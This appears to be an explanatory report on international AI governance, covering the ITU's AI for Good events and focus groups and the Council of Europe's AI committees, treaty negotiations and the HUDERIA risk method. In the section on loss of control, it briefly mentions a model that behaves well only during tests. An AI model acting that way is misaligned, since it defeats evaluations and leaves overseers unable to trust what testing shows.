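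She has said much less about catastrophic risk. In 2020 she included lethal autonomous weapons among the "real threats" from AI. In the 2024 interview she said the biggest misconception about AI was that it had reached human level or was very close, and that this belief put pressure on everyone to use it, which she called "exceptionally dangerous". She was worried about people trusting AI too much, rather than losing control of a very capable system. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and her view of how far it was from human level is much less convincing now. Her point about pressure to adopt it is stronger, because people can feel that pressure even if the technology is not as good as they think.

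### AI for Good and its governance events

The ITU, led by Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has run AI for Good through its secretariat since 2017 to apply AI to the UN's development goals. The programme's community had grown to 28,000 people from over 180 countries by 2024, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. Its main event is a summit in Geneva, and Reinhard Scholl was the summit's programme chair in 2024. The AI for Good Impact Foundation has a separate chair, Ebtesam Almazrouei, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2024* (2024).

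The summit had its first day on governance in 2024, and the people in charge of the governance events have changed every year.

| Event | Date | Who led it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Day | 29 May 2024 | Robert Trager, moderator |
| AI Governance Dialogue | 10 July 2025 | Majed Al Mesmar (United Arab Emirates) and Anne Bouverot (France), co-chairs |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Egriselda López (El Salvador) and Rein Tammsaar (Estonia), co-chairs |

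Scholl gives the 2024 date in *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance*, and Trager's role comes from his preface to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. The speakers that year included Thomas Schneider, then chair of the Council of Europe's AI committee. ITU reported that he wanted governments to regulate AI according to its function and effects.

Co-chairs Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) published ten points under their own names in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*. They described these as their vision, drawing on the discussions, so no government had to agree to the wording. Most of the points concern inclusion, training, transparency and the environment, but two relate more closely to the risks of advanced AI. In one, the co-chairs call for technical standards, benchmarks and audits for safety. In the other, they say that governing computing power and large models becomes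 more important as the models become more capable, and they ask for robust risk assessments. They do not say what those assessments should look for or who should be able to stop a dangerous model.

In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU offered their summary as input to the UN dialogue planned for 2026. The dialogue took place in the same week as the 2026 summit but was a UN-wide event. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office jointly served as its secretariat, according to eTrade for all, a partnership that supports online trade in developing countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that representatives of more than 170 countries attended.

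López and Tammsaar, who appeared together at the press event in United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, were most concerned with who takes part. López described the dialogue to UN News (2026) as the first UN platform for discussing AI governance, and wanted people from outside government to join. Tammsaar complained that the many existing discussions were never brought together, and hoped for a "Dialogue of the dialogues". Yoshua Bengio, the former GPAI co-chair, focused more on the technology's future. He told UN News that more governments needed to understand the scenarios for how AI might develop, and that the world lacked the right tools to govern it.

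### The ITU's focus groups

The ITU's more technical work on AI has taken place in focus groups. Thomas Wiegand, a German engineer known for his work on video compression, chaired the group on AI for health, which the ITU ran with the World Health Organization from 2018 to 2023. Slawomir Stanczak chaired a group on machine learning in 5G networks, created in 2017, and Monique Kuglitsch chaired one on natural disasters, created in 2020. All three worked at Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in Berlin. Bryn Balcombe, who came from motorsport technology, led a group on self-driving vehicles from 2019. The group considered what a car's software should be able to recall and explain if the car hit a child and nobody else saw the accident.

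Wiegand's group wanted a fair way to test medical AI. It split into smaller teams, each responsible for a task such as detecting tuberculosis or identifying the snake that bit a patient. Each team would define its task, agree on what counted as a correct answer and gather test cases that developers had never seen. It could then run different companies' programs on the same cases and compare the scores.

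Keeping the test data secret was important because a program can score well on cases its developers trained it on, or on very similar ones, and then fail on new patients. A program trained on images from one hospital's scanners, or on patients of mostly one age or skin colour, may also make more mistakes elsewhere. Hidden cases from several places can reveal both problems, but not how doctors will use the program or whether it will still work after a hospital buys new equipment.

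The work of Wiegand's group was specific enough that a developer could fail a test based on it, whereas it is hard to test a developer against a principle such as fairness. But the group could not license a medical product or order a hospital to stop using one.

Bogdan-Martin speaks about risk much more broadly. In 2023 she called for "guardrails to ensure AI is safe, responsible and inclusive", and in 2024 she told participants that the summit now focused much more on governance. Her 2025 speech covered the global AI race, its effects on diplomacy and jobs, and the gaps between countries in their ability to develop and use AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). As an example of AI's benefits, she cited AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and helped researchers look for new drugs. At the end of the 2025 summit she urged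 people to treat AI "not as an end, but as a means to do good", ITU reported.

Her main concern is that many countries will miss the benefits of AI, whereas Wiegand's group worked on the danger that a program will misdiagnose a patient. The two problems are connected, because a country without its own test data or specialists has to trust a foreign developer's claims.

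## Who chaired the Council of Europe's AI committees

Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland and Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain have chaired the Council of Europe's AI committees since 2019. The main text they worked on is a treaty, unlike UNESCO's Recommendation, so governments were arguing over obligations they might have to carry out.

| Committee | Chair | Main result |
|---|---|---|
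| CAHAI, 2019 to 2021 | Gregor Strojin | Feasibility study, December 2020 |
| CAI, April 2022 to September 2024 | Thomas Schneider | Framework Convention, May 2024 |
| CAI, September 2024 to the end of 2025 | Mario Hernández Ramos | HUDERIA, November 2024 |
| CDNET, from 2026 | Mario Hernández Ramos | First plenary, April 2026 |

Strojin was an adviser to the president of Slovenia's Supreme Court. His vice-chair was Peggy Valcke, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) on a meeting of one of CAHAI's working groups. Schneider, an ambassador and deputy director of the Swiss communications office (OFCOM), sat in the same group, so he already knew the material when he took over. Russia also had a member in the group, but the Council of Europe expelled the country in March 2022, a few weeks before the CAI first met.

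Schneider chaired the CAI for almost two and a half years, longer than the normal two-year limit, so the Council of Europe probably made an exception for the treaty. At its September 2024 plenary, the committee elected Hernández Ramos, a professor of constitutional law at the Complutense University of Madrid, as chair and Schneider as vice-chair. The Council of Europe confirms that the two hold the same posts at CDNET.

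### Strojin's feasibility study

CAHAI unanimously adopted its feasibility study. One option in the study was a framework convention, a treaty that sets out broad principles and leaves each state to decide how to apply them. The study gave three reasons for this option: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

Strojin also kept the non-binding options open. In January 2021 he told the working group that CAHAI would prepare elements for both binding and non-binding instruments. A consultation that year, with more than 200 participants, found broad support for a binding instrument but disagreement about whether it should regulate companies directly (Hoxtell 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). CAHAI published its proposed elements in December 2021 and left that dispute to Schneider's committee.

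### How Schneider's committee negotiated the treaty

The 46 member states had the votes. Eleven other states took part, including Mexico, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay, but China did not. Hoxtell interviewed people familiar with the talks and found that the European Commission and the United States dominated them.

The Commission deliberately slowed the negotiations until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, because the EU was still working on its own AI Act. Serious negotiation therefore began in spring 2023, a year after Schneider became chair. The committee had planned to finish that September but finished in March 2024. American officials wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, but they pushed for a treaty that covered only the public sector because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies.

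Schneider's influence over the wording was greatest at the start. He and the secretariat prepared a revised "Zero Draft", and in January 2023 the committee agreed to use it as the basis for its work. Anyone who wanted to remove a provision then had to argue against existing text. The plenary commented on each chapter, a smaller drafting group rewrote it, and the secretariat sent the new version back to the plenary with explanations.

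The drafting group was open only to potential parties to the treaty, which excluded civil society organisations. They could still speak in the plenary but could not watch governments write the text. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) from the January meeting, the committee had agreed to this arrangement the previous September. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a different account from the news site Euractiv, whose anonymous sources said that the United States had asked for a closed group, that nobody had taken a formal decision, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded the proposal as agreed.

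The official record cannot settle this, because the complaint is about how the secretariat wrote that record. But in January the committee considered the observers' objections and chose not to change the arrangement, so governments had clearly accepted it by then. At the same meeting they endorsed Schneider's proposals for keeping the process inclusive and admitted four more organisations as observers, including the European consumer organisation BEUC.

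Schneider defended the secrecy a few weeks later, after someone leaked delegations' positions. He called the leaks unacceptable and said delegates needed to be able to take positions without being quoted in public, according to the Council of Europe's February *List of Decisions* (2023). He has a point, because a government finds it harder to abandon a position it has defended publicly. But the secrecy also prevents citizens from finding out which governments asked for weaker wording.

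### Private companies and national security

The Zero Drafts covered the AI activities of both public bodies and companies. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international* (2023) reported that by June 2023 the United States was leading a push to leave companies out. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the dispute stalled the talks in January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign.

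Under the compromise, the rules for a company depend on whether it acts for a public authority. States must apply the treaty to their public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that decides benefit claims for a city. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking other appropriate measures, and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway and the EU chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations, which the EU will do through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Because voluntary measures can count, a company could face enforceable law in one country and only a code of conduct in another, with both governments complying with the treaty.

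Campaigners also lost much of the argument over security. In a joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs*, groups including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch asked governments to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The final treaty does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence. According to the Council of Europe, it also excludes research and development, except where testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

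The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the treaty did not cover companies and public bodies equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

### Whether the final text was weaker

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vladislava Stoyanova compared the published drafts and concluded that negotiators had lowered the level of protection. Most of the important cuts appeared in the July 2023 draft. Negotiators removed the direct rules on companies and the idea of an "AI subject", a person affected by a system. Along with that idea, they removed several rights, including the right to see the relevant records and the right to have a human review a decision.

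States that join the treaty must still make sure that people can get enough information to challenge a decision and can complain to an authority. They must also provide for telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. Unlike the July 2023 draft, the final treaty does not call this last protection a right or add the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human instead.

Stoyanova could not trace the cuts to particular governments because the Council of Europe keeps negotiating positions confidential, as it commonly does with its treaties. She argues that the treaty's general wording does not necessarily weaken its obligations, and that its principles could guide the development of human rights law.

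The main defence of the looser text is that more countries could sign it. Hoxtell found that European negotiators accepted flexible wording to get a more global treaty, and that they gave up little by doing so because the AI Act would still apply inside the EU. Schneider similarly argues that the treaty leaves countries enough room to fit its principles into their own legal traditions, so that their rules can work together without being identical.

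The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay signed the treaty, which supports this defence of the compromise, since they might otherwise have stayed away. But none of them has ratified it yet, and a signature alone does not make its obligations binding.

### Where the treaty stands

The treaty is not in force. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Council of Europe (2026) counted Albania as the 21st signatory in June 2026. Only the EU has ratified it. The European Parliament gave its approval in March 2026, according to CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* (2026), and the EU completed ratification on 15 May. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, showed the same totals in October.

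The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Switzerland, Schneider's country, has signed the convention but not ratified it. Its government intends to ratify, but first plans to consult on draft legislation by the end of 2026.

Some websites misreport the treaty's status. For example, the site BABL AI announced in an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) that the treaty would enter into force in November 2025 after ratifications by countries including Britain, France and Norway. None of the three has ratified it. The safest place to check is the official list kept by the Council of Europe's treaty office.

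### Hernández Ramos and HUDERIA

Hernández Ramos took over once the treaty was open for signature, and his first task was to finish HUDERIA, a method for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In January 2023 the committee had already accepted Schneider's proposal to develop HUDERIA as a separate, non-binding document. This spared governments from negotiating a detailed method as treaty law, but it means a state can join the treaty and use a different method.

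HUDERIA has four steps. Suppose that a city wants to use software to pick out benefit claims for a fraud check:

1. *Context-based risk analysis.* The city looks at how the developer built the system, where staff will use it and whom it could affect. It then decides whether the risks call for a fuller assessment.
2. *Stakeholder engagement.* It identifies the people most likely to be affected, such as claimants with disabilities or poor command of the language, and asks them what could go wrong.
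3. *Risk and impact assessment.* It judges each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. Wrongly stopping a family's income scores badly even if the city later repays the money, because the family may have lost its home by then.
4. *Mitigation plan.* The city decides how to prevent or reduce the harms, who is responsible and how claimants can get a mistake put right.

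The city has to repeat the assessment as the system or its use changes. The method is thorough, but the result depends heavily on who carries it out, since a city that has already paid for the software has a reason to find the risks acceptable.

Hernández Ramos acknowledged that other methods for assessing human rights risks already existed, but he thought HUDERIA was new in combining technical and social factors with the Council of Europe's body of law, especially on democracy and the rule of law. Schneider has also emphasised the need for such tools. According to the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum* (2026), he argued as vice-chair of CDNET that sound legal principles require concrete mechanisms that public authorities can use.

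Hernández Ramos puts more weight than Schneider on a common standard for binding rules. In his statement as chair, on the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, he welcomed the first legally binding treaty on AI and wanted its obligations to serve as a standard for societies everywhere that put human beings at their core. That goal is harder to reconcile with the freedom the treaty gives governments in dealing with private companies, because two countries can share a principle such as accountability and still give people very different protection.

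### Schneider's comparison with engines

Schneider has argued for several years that governments should regulate AI much as they regulate engines. At the ITU's governance day in 2024, he said that societies regulate drivers and infrastructure and protect the people affected. The ITU reported him as saying that what matters is "not the engine; it's the function of the engine".

He developed the argument at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. AI is automating cognitive labour as engines automated physical labour. People put engines into vehicles and factory machines, and over 200 years they developed thousands of technical, legal and social norms for the different uses. Nobody expects a single institution or instrument to govern all these uses. International rules are also more uniform for aircraft, which cross borders, than for cars, which drive on the left in some countries and on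 the right in others. Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, concluded that AI needs a similar mixture of norms, including the treaty.

This works well for harm to people's rights, which depends heavily on context. The same language model can help someone write a birthday poem or help an official rank asylum claims, and only the second use calls for a right of appeal. Medical and financial regulators also know their own fields better than a general AI authority would.

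But governments regulate engines as products too. An aircraft engine needs its own safety certificate, and in many countries manufacturers must show that an engine meets emission limits before they can sell it. Some hazards come with the engine, whatever machine it drives. Schneider allowed for this in New Delhi by including rules for "the engines themselves", although his 2024 remarks had seemed to dismiss such rules.

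Some AI laws work the same way. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, whatever their customers do with them. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it has that ability before anyone chooses a use for it, and a bank that later uses the model for customer service cannot fix the problem. The engine comparison is therefore a good argument for regulating uses, but a poor argument against also regulating models.

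Schneider's point about institutions is stronger, because no single body could sensibly write the rules for medical AI, hiring software and weapons. But aviation has a specialised UN agency that sets common safety standards, so his comparison is compatible with an international body for only the most capable AI models.

Schneider said in New Delhi that AI may be at least as transformative as the printing press, radio, television, the internet and engines combined. In *Geneva as a stage*, an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, he said that legislative procedures had become too slow for technological developments. He wanted democracies to find quicker ways to adapt their rules, possibly with the help of AI. If he is right on both points, governments cannot expect to have anything like the 200 years they have had to work out rules for engines.

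### What the chairs have said about losing control of AI

Schneider's New Delhi speech was about whether people use AI "for good and not for bad", according to the transcript on Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). He wanted AI to strengthen people's dignity and autonomy and to benefit everyone rather than a few. These are concerns about rights and unequal distribution. He did not discuss loss of control in the speech or in the SATW interview.

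Hernández Ramos did not mention loss of control in his statement as chair. He described risk as the severity and likelihood of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. His definition does not exclude loss of control, since a system that escaped human control could damage all three. But HUDERIA starts from a particular use in a particular setting, so an assessor who follows it is more likely to notice a biased benefits system than a model that behaves well only during tests.

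Strojin's view is harder to establish. 1848's *Gregor Strojin and Peggy Valcke*, a short press profile, linked their work to growing Western anxiety about what authoritarian states could do with powerful AI. The journalist gave this explanation without quoting either of them on it. In the January 2021 minutes, Strojin discussed how to organise the committee's work and did not address loss of control.

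The treaty also exempts research and development, except where testing may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It may therefore not cover a loss of control that begins while a company is still developing a model. A government could argue that dangerous tests fall under the exception, but judging by the published explanations, the negotiators did not write it with loss of control specifically in mind.

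### The Geneva summit of 2027

Schneider is now helping to prepare the next global AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. On 1 April 2026 he moderated a preparatory discussion in Zürich with Markus Reubi, the foreign ministry's project lead for the summit, and Daniel Stauffacher, founder of the ICT4Peace Foundation. About 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society took part, according to ICT4Peace (2026).

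Schneider asked the participants what Switzerland could do better than other countries, where governments already broadly agreed, and which concrete results people were waiting for. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) records that they wanted practical tools rather than another declaration of principles. They raised military AI, surveillance and the future of work, and some wanted to move the debate from "risk rhetoric alone" towards resilience and good practice.

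The Swiss government has since chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with one priority for prosperity and another for trustworthy, responsible and safe use, according to OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Schneider's ministry leads the preparations, but he does not coordinate them overall. In August 2026 the government gave that role to Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).
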